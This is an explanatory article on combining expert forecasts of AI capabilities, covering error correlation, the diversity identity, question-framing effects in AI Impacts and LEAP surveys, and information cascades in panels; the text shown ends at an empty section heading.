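# Expert forecasts of AI capabilities: separate answers, panel discussion and how to combine them

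## What a panel of experts is asked for, and why independence matters

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements of uncertain quantities, usually as probabilities or ranges. In forecasts about AI, the uncertain quantity is mostly a capability trajectory, meaning how a stated ability changes over time. Examples are the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by year, or the date when a system reaches a milestone. A panel's organiser has two basic options. Under independent scoring, each expert answers without seeing the others' answers, and a formula combines them. Under panel deliberation, the experts exchange answers or arguments before the final estimate is fixed. The better option depends a good deal on how far the experts' errors have a common source.

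### When a trend line is not enough

Extending the trend in past scores may well predict a well-measured skill better than a panel can over the next year or so. But the trend can't be extended once systems score near the top of a benchmark. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years of release. Other abilities have never had a good measure. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain that when the OECD set out to track AI capabilities for education and employment policy, it found plenty of benchmarks, but most covered narrow tasks and nobody had grouped them into broad areas that a policy maker could use. The project therefore asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in tests written for humans.

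A trend can also speed up or slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). One wave of the survey covered AI research itself. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, some experts believe that AI systems that help build better AI systems will set off an explosion of capabilities. Past scores alone cannot show how strong this feedback loop will become, so someone has to judge it.

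Panels and trend lines can rely on the same evidence. The OECD's experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, and the project eventually began to work from those results directly, using expert judgement for the domains that lacked them. An expert adds little by extending the public trend line, but she can offer a view on whether the trend will hold and on abilities that no benchmark covers.

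### What an expert supplies

An expert can answer with a probability, a date or a range. To get a probability, the organiser fixes the event and the year. For example, the median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI systems will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). To get a date, the organiser fixes the probability instead of the year. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a survey from the early 2010s, asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence". For a range, each expert in the panels that Cooke analyses in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) gave a low, a middle and a high value, which they thought the true value had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively,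 of falling below.

All of these are points on one curve. Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 25% by 2030, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2042 and 90% by 2060. The curve through those points is her cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. Reading the curve the other way, from a probability to a year, gives a quantile. Her 25% quantile is 2030, and her 50% quantile, or median, is 2034. Half of her probability lies between 2030 and 2042.

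The same terms can describe a set of answers from different people. Suppose five experts have medians of 2030, 2032, 2034, 2040 and 2060. The median of the five is 2034. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 2032 to 2040 (conventions differ slightly for small sets). The mean is 2039, five years later than the median, because one late answer raises it. The gap can be much larger in real surveys. In one group of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2048 and the mean was 2092. Respondents could not give a date before the survey but could choose one as late as the year 5000, so answers could fall much further above the median than below it.

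### Two kinds of spread

The example contains two spreads that people often confuse. One is the expert's own uncertainty, with half her probability between 2030 and 2042. The other is disagreement between experts, whose medians have an interquartile range of 2032 to 2040. Neither is an estimate of the other. If all five experts drew the same wide curve, the interquartile range of their medians would be zero, even though each of them would consider both 2028 and 2060 plausible. Five experts who were each sure of their own date to within a few months could still have medians with an interquartile range of decades.

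Murphy and colleagues find that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts. A chart that shows only the spread of the experts' medians therefore leaves out about half of that variation.

A narrow spread between people's answers also does not show that they are right. Baret and colleagues reasonably treat a low interquartile range as a possible sign of consensus, but a panel can agree and still be wrong. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a language model forecast economic figures under many different personas. The personas hardly disagreed, with interquartile ranges mostly below 0.001 percentage points, about a hundredth of the human forecasters' ranges. Yet their accuracy was mixed, as they beat the humans on growth two years ahead (an error of 0.60 against 0.90) and lost on one set of current-year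 inflation forecasts (0.10 against 0.01). Human experts are far less uniform than that, but Cooke, using 40 panels for which the true values became known, also concludes that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

### Combining by formula or by agreement

An organiser can combine many experts' answers into one forecast by arithmetic or by asking the experts to agree on one. Baret and colleagues call these mathematical and behavioural aggregation. In mathematical aggregation, the organiser averages the separate answers, with equal weights or with more weight for experts who have done well on test questions. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they reach a common answer, often with a facilitator. Various named protocols combine the two methods.

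One advantage of discussion is that someone who has read the relevant paper can say so, and the others can defer to her. An equal-weight average counts her answer the same as that of someone who has never heard of the paper. Unequal weights could correct for this, but good weights are hard to obtain, and experts may resent them. Discussion can also fail through anchoring or information cascades. Anchoring pulls estimates towards a number that people saw or considered beforehand, whether or not it is informative. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and disregard their own information, so later choices add no evidence.

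Both failures make answers more alike. To see what that costs, it helps to know what the differences between answers were contributing.

### The diversity identity

Let the experts' answers be x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, let m be their mean, and let t be the truth. Each expert's error splits into two parts, her distance from the group's mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

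Now square both sides and average over the experts. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t), but the distances from the mean add up to zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. What remains, after moving one term across, is

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the answers, meaning their variance. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, cite this as the "diversity prediction theorem". It is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, provided that the group's answer is the mean and error is measured as squared error.

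If three experts answer 2, 6 and 10 and the truth is 5, their mean is 6 and the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average 11.67. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 0 and 16, which average 10.67. The group's squared error is the difference between these two averages: 11.67 − 10.67 = 1. It is much smaller than the typical expert's because the errors of the low and high answers partly cancel in the mean.

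Suppose the three then see each other's answers and move to 5, 6 and 7. The mean is still 6 and the group's squared error is still 1. The average individual squared error has dropped to 1.67, so each expert can reasonably think the exchange has helped her, or at least done no harm. Diversity has dropped by the same amount, to 0.67. Because the range has shrunk from eight units to two, an outsider would think the panel much surer than before, although its combined answer is no better. The truth was well inside the original range but is now at the edge, and it would fall outside if the answers converged a little more, to 5.5, 6 and 6.5.

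Lorenz and colleagues observed much the same thing with real people. They put 144 students into groups of twelve and asked each group six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the number of assaults in a year. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw either the group's average or all the individual answers on some questions, and nothing on others. With feedback, the answers became much less diverse, but the group's error fell only slightly, mostly among those who saw the average. The true value tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, and the students became more confident. The students exchanged only numbers, so the experiment did not test what happens when an AI researcher tells a panel about a result the others have missed.

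Diversity helps when it comes from experts who know different things and so err in different directions. Under the identity, wild answers don't necessarily help, because they can raise the average individual error as much as they raise diversity. If −4, 6 and 16 replace 2, 6 and 10, diversity rises to 66.67, but the average individual error rises to 67.67 and the group's error stays at 1.

The identity also doesn't determine which scale to use for averaging. The students' guesses had a long upper tail. For the assaults question, their plain mean was 135,051, while the true figure was 9,272. Across the questions, the plain mean was closer to the truth than the individual first answers in only 21.3% of cases, while an average of logarithms was closer in 77.1%. Answers about dates raise the same problem because they have a long tail of late dates.

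### How many experts a panel is really worth

Averaging experts' forecasts cancels out their errors only if those errors differ. If every expert on a panel relies on the same flawed benchmark, all of them err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that error.

The size of the loss is easy to derive. Treat each expert's error as a random quantity with mean zero and variance v, and let the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the mean of n answers is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

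[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

A panel of k fully independent experts would have a variance of v/k. Set the two equal and solve for k:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the effective number of experts. As n grows, k approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Broomell and Budescu give the formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* and credit it to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

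| Experts on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a modest correlation of 0.3, 20 experts are equivalent to about 3.0 independent ones and 300 are equivalent to about 3.3, so the extra 280 people add about a third of an independent expert. The formula assumes equal variances and equal correlations, which no real panel has, but *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also reaches the 1/r limit, starting from a model of how experts arrive at probabilities.

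Nobody can yet say with confidence what r is for AI forecasters, because so few of their long-range forecasts have come due, but other fields offer some guidance. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures need careful reading because the r in the formula is the correlation between experts' errors, and two people's forecasts will correlate simply because they track the same quantity. Cooke makes this point and measures dependence relative to the true values. His average across 40 panels is 0.39, which would cap a panel at the equivalent of about 2.6 independent experts (the figure is approximate because his measure differs slightly from the one in the formula). *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 language models that graded text, which would lower the cap to between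 1.4 and 2.0.

Broomell and Budescu list several reasons for dependence between experts that apply well to AI research, including shared data, similar training and open discussion of the same public reports. Yet Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. This disagreement is evidence that r is not close to 1, but r could still be well above 0, because experts whose forecasts are spread over thirty years may still all be too late.

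The spread of answers cannot reveal this, as the two results of this section together show. With 20 experts and r = 0.3, the formulas give an expected squared error for the group of 0.34v and an expected diversity of 0.67v. If r is 0.8 instead, the group's error rises to 0.81v and diversity falls to 0.19v, so the panel with the larger error disagrees less. A bias shared by all the experts is even harder to detect, because it shifts every answer equally and does not change the spread.

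An organiser therefore has reason to care less about headcount. Recruiting is difficult: the OECD project approached 170 experienced computer scientists for one survey, offering some of them 800 euros, and 18 completed it. Broomell and Budescu report Hogarth's earlier result that a new expert who lowers the panel's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better individual record. By the formula, twenty experts from one field, at r = 0.3, are worth 3.0 independent experts. Ten from that field and ten from another, with the same correlation inside each field and none across, are worth 5.4. Zero correlation across fields is unlikely when everybody reads the same AI news, but even part of that gain exceeds what 280 more experts from the first field would add. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that letting experts see one another's answers tends to make their predictions more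 positively correlated, which can worsen the crowd's performance.

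## Wording the question and collecting separate answers

Even when experts answer separately, they all read the same question, and its wording can shift all their estimates in the same direction. The simplest such effect is anchoring, which psychologists have studied for half a century.

### Anchors in the laboratory

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

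Professionals' estimates also shift toward numbers they have just seen. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, let estate agents inspect a house and told different agents different listing prices. Those given a higher price valued the house more highly. A listing price carries some information, so following it isn't clearly a mistake. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, had German legal professionals roll loaded dice, which carry no information about the right sentence, before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a low roll and about eight after a high one.

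Anchoring has replicated well when people must compare the anchor with the quantity before they answer. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four such anchoring questions in 36 samples and found large effects. Other uses of anchors have replicated less well. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary number had changed the payment people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, found no reliable effect from numbers that merely appear nearby.

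A forecasting question looks more like the cases that replicate, because an expert can't give the chance of an event within 10, 20 and 50 years without thinking about those years. None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, though, so they give a reason to expect steering but don't show how large it would be.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The best evidence on size comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. For one question, respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The term refers to the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

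A random half of the respondents got a fixed-years framing, which asks how likely the milestone is by given years. The other half got a fixed-probabilities framing, which asks in how many years the milestone reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Both framings ask for points on the same cumulative curve, so they should agree. Suppose half the experts expect even odds within 20 years. Each of those experts must put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more, so the median answer to "how likely within 20 years?" must be at least 50%. (Averages would not have to match in this way, but medians do.)

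The answers differed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) includes a table of the median answers before any curve-fitting, along with a parallel question about occupations.

| Median answer, 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
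| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of machines doing every task. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% at 20 years, which reached 50% only at 40 years. Each group had more than 800 people, so random differences between the groups are a poor explanation for the gap. Answers about a single job, retail sales, showed the same pattern. The median respondent given fixed years put the chance at 50% by 2043, while about 85% of those given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier.

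To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The average reaches a 50% chance after 34 years for people given fixed years, and after 17 years for people given fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, falls between these results because it comes from pooling the two groups.

The 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the pooled date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. That movement is still informative because respondents answered nearly identical questions in both years. Within the fixed-probabilities group alone, the typical date moved about 12 years closer. Consistent wording lets readers compare forecasts over time even when nobody knows how far to trust the dates themselves. Comparing different surveys is riskier because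 their question formats can differ. Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities, which in the AI Impacts surveys gives earlier dates, whereas LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems fixed the year.

Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts surveyed researchers a fourth time in 2024. According to its *FAQ* on methods, it keeps all the framings because earlier answers were sensitive to them.

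Nobody has established why the gap arises. The fixed-years version includes dates up to 50 years away, which may suggest to respondents that the organisers consider such dates normal. The fixed-probabilities version includes no years, but respondents had to name a date for a 90% chance even if they doubted that the milestone would ever arrive, unless they wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Anchoring is a reasonable guess for part of the gap, but the survey can't isolate its effect because it compares two whole formats.

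No one knows which framing is more accurate. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and give the two equal weight. That is sensible given the uncertainty, but it doesn't make the midpoint right. The survey also used both framings to ask about 39 narrower tasks, and those answers may eventually help show which is more accurate. The earliest date in the fixed-years version is 2033, ten years after the survey.

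### Tasks and occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect than changing the question's format. Some respondents forecast when all occupations would become fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the one for tasks, or earlier.

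The pooled date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. There was also a gap in 2022, when the dates were 2060 and 2164, and in 2016, when they were 2061 and 2138. It appeared under both framings of the question. Under fixed probabilities, the median researcher gave 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Under fixed years, the chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

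The two questions also differ in their assumptions and in what preceded them. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question, unlike the tasks question, followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then one about an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may give a later date for all jobs. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or answer about adoption despite the instruction. If so, part of the gap arises because respondents were forecasting two different events, not because their answers were inconsistent.

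An organiser could separate these causes by independently varying the noun, the instruction about science and the preceding questions, which makes eight versions. The 2023 survey had about 2,490 usable answers to the two questions together, so each version would have had about 310, more than the roughly 250 estimates the survey collected for each narrow task.

One other result weakly favours the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, much nearer the tasks answer (24 years) than the occupations answer (93). But human-level performance in one area is a much smaller achievement than machines doing everything, so the result can't settle which question researchers answered more sensibly. Reporting only 2047 omits the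 much later date from the occupations question, which is why Adamczewski merges the two questions before he states a date.

### LEAP as a working case

LEAP also collects separate answers, but it puts much more effort into each one. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute invited highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, staff at AI companies and policy researchers, and it let invitees recommend others. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals and 61 of the 719 computer scientists on the institute's list had completed at least one survey. Weighting the answers to match the people first targeted does not change the main conclusions, but weights can correct only for recorded traits.

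The panel began in June 2025 and answers a survey every month. Each question comes with background information, a historical value where one exists, and resolution criteria, the rules that determine which outcome counts. For most quantities, experts give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They also write reasons for their forecasts. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, compared with about 16 for the AI Impacts survey.

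AI Impacts offered experts a flat $50, while the institute ties part of the reward to accuracy through a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. For questions that resolve soon, this gives experts a reason to think and to be candid. It does not correct the effect of a misleading question, because an expert influenced by an anchor sincerely believes the number she reports.

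Experts' answers in LEAP are most independent the first time a question appears, when each expert gives a first-round estimate before seeing anyone else's. Once the institute reports results, panelists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's, and from the second year it will repeat earlier questions. An expert who answers a repeated question alone may still be influenced by the forecasts she has seen. Agreement in later waves will therefore be harder to interpret than agreement in the first.

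An organiser can also accidentally give a whole panel the same wrong number, as happened in LEAP. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The page showed a current figure of 2%, from an early version of a working paper, and the median forecast was 18%. A later version of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%.

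It is hard to know what the experts would have said if they had seen the newer figure. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth would now say 37%. One who added 16 percentage points to the baseline would say 20%, and one who pictured working life in 2030 without using the baseline would stay at 18%. The published forecast is the same in all three cases. Murphy and colleagues disclose the discrepancy, so readers can at least see that the experts did not make the "more than fourfold growth" comparison.

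### The three-scenario question

LEAP drew criticism in November 2025 over a question about AI progress in general. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The first release of the report presented these figures as the chance that the world would most closely mirror each scenario.

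*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to both the options and the reporting. The slow scenario includes a lot of progress, with AI able to do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots able to load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no option for stagnation, so the critic worried that calling this scenario "slow" would make it seem like the least progress anyone could expect.

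The reporting error is easier to demonstrate. Let p be an expert's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let a be the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it is not. The share she should forecast, on average, is

pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 5% chance and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.04 + 0.19 = 23%. Another expert gives rapid progress a 40% chance but expects the panel to be cautious, with 50% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His forecast is 0.20 + 0.03, also 23%. An expert's forecast equals their own probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when they are certain that every panelist will choose correctly. Some respondents probably also overlooked the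 wording and gave their own probability of the scenario, and the data don't show which ones did.

One of the report's authors replied on the forum, noting that such posts are not official positions of the institute. He argued that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panelists could understand this. He added that some people think the slow scenario has already happened. He said a fuller set of scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered the extremes. He defended asking about the panel's later choice because it gives a number the institute can score and pay for, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was "rapid". He accepted that the report should include the "best matching" qualification. The institute went further and by early December 2025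 had reworded the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction makes the sentence match the question, but it can't recover the probabilities that many readers wanted or show whether the slow scenario acted as an anchor. The critic is right that answers to one version of a question can't show whether its wording biased them. To test for this, the institute would have to give some panelists a version with a lower floor and compare the answers. The author said that LEAP is testing framing and that results will follow.

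The same post cites a more extreme case from the institute's earlier work. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The LEAP author replied that this is a problem with measuring very small probabilities, not with phrasing in general. That seems fair for most capability forecasts, which rarely concern one-in-a-million chances, but the result is a good reason to distrust small probabilities given as percentages.

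### Choices before the survey goes out

Incoherent answers are easy to spot. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers in which the chance of having reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Answers influenced by the question's wording usually pass such checks because each expert's numbers are coherent. The influence can be detected only when two groups who saw different versions of the question disagree by more than chance would explain.

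Randomly assigning respondents to two framings is therefore the most useful test, and it is practical in a large survey. Splitting the sample in half raises the standard error of each group's estimate by about 40%. In a panel of 20, each group would have only ten people, so a gap of several years could be due to chance. The organiser can instead ask every expert both versions of the question and return any contradictory answers for the expert to resolve. This takes more of the experts' time, and their first answers may anchor their second. AI Impacts gives each respondent only one framing to avoid confusion. It also asks test respondents to explain aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. Even a small panel can do this, and it might have caught the confusion over the scenario question.

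The order of the estimates matters for a similar reason. An expert who writes down her best estimate first may choose low and high values too close to it. The IDEA protocol, a structured method for running a panel, asks for the low and high values before the best estimate. This adds almost no work, although an expert may find it odd to give limits before settling on a central figure. If the order affects the answers, experts who start with the best estimate will give noticeably narrower ranges.

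Whether to show experts a current baseline is a harder decision. Without one, some experts will start from an outdated or mistaken figure, and the panel's disagreement will partly reflect who has read the latest report. But if the baseline is wrong, showing it can introduce the same error into everyone's answers. Where the current value is uncertain, the organiser can show the range and its source instead of a single figure. If the panel is large enough, the organiser can also withhold the baseline from a random group and compare the answers to see how much the others relied on it. Answers that cluster at round multiples of the displayed figure also suggest reliance on it, but this is weaker evidence because people like round numbers anyway.

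An expert's own last answer is also an anchor. Showing it to her saves time and keeps her from giving a different number only because she forgot the old one, but it may also hold her near a number she would no longer choose. If experts who see their old answers change their estimates much less than experts who don't, the organiser still has to judge how much of the difference comes from anchoring and how much from consistency. Asking for the new estimate first, then showing the old one and letting her revise, adds a step but records both the new estimate and any revision.

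Precise resolution criteria keep experts from interpreting the same question differently, and forecasts can't be scored without them. They take time to write and read, and respondents can still misunderstand the question. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents had misread it. If experts' written reasons describe different events, or their answers fall into two distant clusters, the organiser should suspect the wording before concluding that they disagree about AI. Making a question precise can also replace what people care about with something easier to score, as when LEAP asked about panelists' votes instead of progress itself. The organiser can address this by asking for both an unscored probability that progress will be rapid and a scored forecast of the panel's choice, and labelling the two results separately.

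## How early answers steer a live panel

When experts answer in turn in front of each other, early answers can distort later ones, even if the question is well worded and nobody is careless or eager to please. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) show why, using models in which people decide one after another. Each person sees what the earlier ones chose but not the evidence behind their choices.

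### Votes cast in turn

Suppose eleven experts are asked whether an AI system will pass a test by the end of next year. Yes and no are equally likely at the outset. Each expert has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They vote aloud in a fixed order, and each wants only to be right.

The first expert follows her own evidence and votes, for example, yes, so everyone can infer what her evidence was. If the second expert's evidence also points to yes, he votes yes. If it points to no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

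When the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third expert is in the same position as the first. When both are yes, she should vote yes even if her own evidence points to no. Her evidence offsets the first vote but not the second, which might have been a coin toss but more probably came from real evidence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that yes is right is still 57%. Since she would vote yes whatever her evidence, the fourth expert learns nothing from her vote. The panel is now in a cascade, in which he and everyone after him face the same choice she did and also vote yes.

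If each expert's evidence is right with probability p, the chances after two votes are

right cascade: p(1 + p)/2 = 59.5%

wrong cascade: (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 19.5%

no cascade yet: p(1 − p) = 21%

If no cascade begins, the process starts again with the same odds. The chance that the panel eventually cascades to the right answer is therefore 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, and it settles on the wrong answer the other 25% of the time. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten votes is about 0.04%.

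If the same eleven people voted in secret, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. A majority vote among just three of them, also in secret, would be right 78% of the time. Voting in turn makes the panel only five percentage points more accurate than a single expert, because the result almost never depends on more than the first few people's evidence.

Voting in turn also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Eleven yes votes would make yes more than 99.9% likely if cast in secret, but only 75% likely if cast in turn, the same as after the first two votes.

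Banerjee gives a starker example with two restaurants. The starting odds are 51 to 49 in favour of restaurant A, but 99 of 100 people have private evidence that B is better. The one person whose evidence favours A happens to choose first. The second person's evidence for B cancels the first person's evidence for A, so she follows the starting odds and chooses A, and everyone after her does the same. If she had followed her own evidence, the third person would have chosen B, and so would the rest. Her choice was reasonable for her, but it hid her evidence from everyone after her. Banerjee notes that people who do not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing earlier choices.

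A cascade is also easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public fact, slightly less informative than a single person's private evidence, can make the next person use her own evidence again. They calculate that when private evidence is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. Releasing an average of ten public facts over the sequence raises this to 98%. If people reveal their evidence as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence will reverse the group's choice. An expert who says "yes, though my own tests point the other way" therefore helps the next speaker more than one who just says yes.

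### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model with coloured balls. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, guessed aloud which urn it was, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the periods when it was rational to follow the early guesses. But participants whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which is more often than the theory predicts.

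Anderson and Holt used sequences of only six people, which left little time for a cascade to break. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 students. Each student's private draw pointed to the right answer either 56% or 67% of the time. Only 25 of the 322 sequences settled into one permanent cascade, though in theory nearly all of them should have. The typical sequence had three or more cascades, most of them short.

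The people who broke cascades gave the others useful information, since 84% of them held evidence against the cascade. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in more than 21% of cases, while fewer than 6% of broken right cascades were followed by a wrong one. Groups did correct themselves this way, but slowly, because nearly four in five broken wrong cascades formed again on the same wrong answer.

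Few expert panels have 40 members, so the early part of these sequences is more relevant. When draws were right 67% of the time, a cascade formed and held among the first ten people in 31% of the 20-person sequences and 42% of the 40-person ones. In one extra session, with draws right 75% of the time, 28 of the 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade across all 20 people. The example's 70% lies between 67% and 75%, where the share of unbroken cascades seems to rise steeply, so the experiments don't show precisely how often that panel would get stuck in a cascade.

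People can also make the same choice without ignoring their own evidence, for instance when that evidence agrees with the majority. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. A panel organiser can do the same by asking for a probability with each vote. If an expert votes yes after hearing ten yes votes but gives a probability of 51%, the organiser can see that she is almost undecided, which her vote alone would not show.

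### When experts announce exact numbers

Forecasting panels usually give numerical estimates, and panelists can learn much more from an exact number than from a vote. Suppose three equally skilled experts estimate the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system will reliably complete by a given date. Their private estimates are 8, 4 and 6. The first expert says 8. The second averages that with her own 4 and says 6. If the third knows that she averaged the two, he can recover her private estimate by doubling 6 and subtracting 8. He then averages 8, 4 and his own 6, and also says 6, an answer that includes everyone's evidence with equal weight.

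*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of this research, describes cascades as the case in which learning from others stops completely. Having people answer with exact numbers usually prevents this. The 1992 paper cites a proof by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right choice when the range of choices is continuous. People still herd in Banerjee's main model, which also has a continuous range, but in that model only an exactly correct choice earns anything. Someone rewarded for being close has a reason to shift her answer a little when her evidence differs, and the others can see that shift.

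Strict cascades are therefore a danger mainly when a panel votes by show of hands or chooses between a few options, such as "before 2030" and "after 2030". Rounding probabilities creates some of the same danger. If an expert's evidence moves her from 50% to 52% but she says "about 50%", the next speaker learns nothing from that evidence.

To recover private estimates, listeners also need to know how each speaker weighed the earlier answers, and in a live discussion they rarely do. If the third expert takes the second one's 6 as a fresh estimate, he averages it with the first expert's 8 and his own 6 and says 6.7. He has then counted the first expert's evidence twice, because the second expert's answer already included it.

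This error does not shrink as more people speak. Suppose each expert announces the average of her own private estimate and all the numbers she has heard, treating each as independent. The first expert's estimate then has a weight of ½ in the second announcement, (1 + ½ + 0)/3 = ½ in the third, and (1 + ½ + ½ + 0)/4 = ½ in the fourth. It keeps that weight in every later announcement, whereas equal weighting in a panel of eleven would give it one eleventh.

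### One speaker at a time

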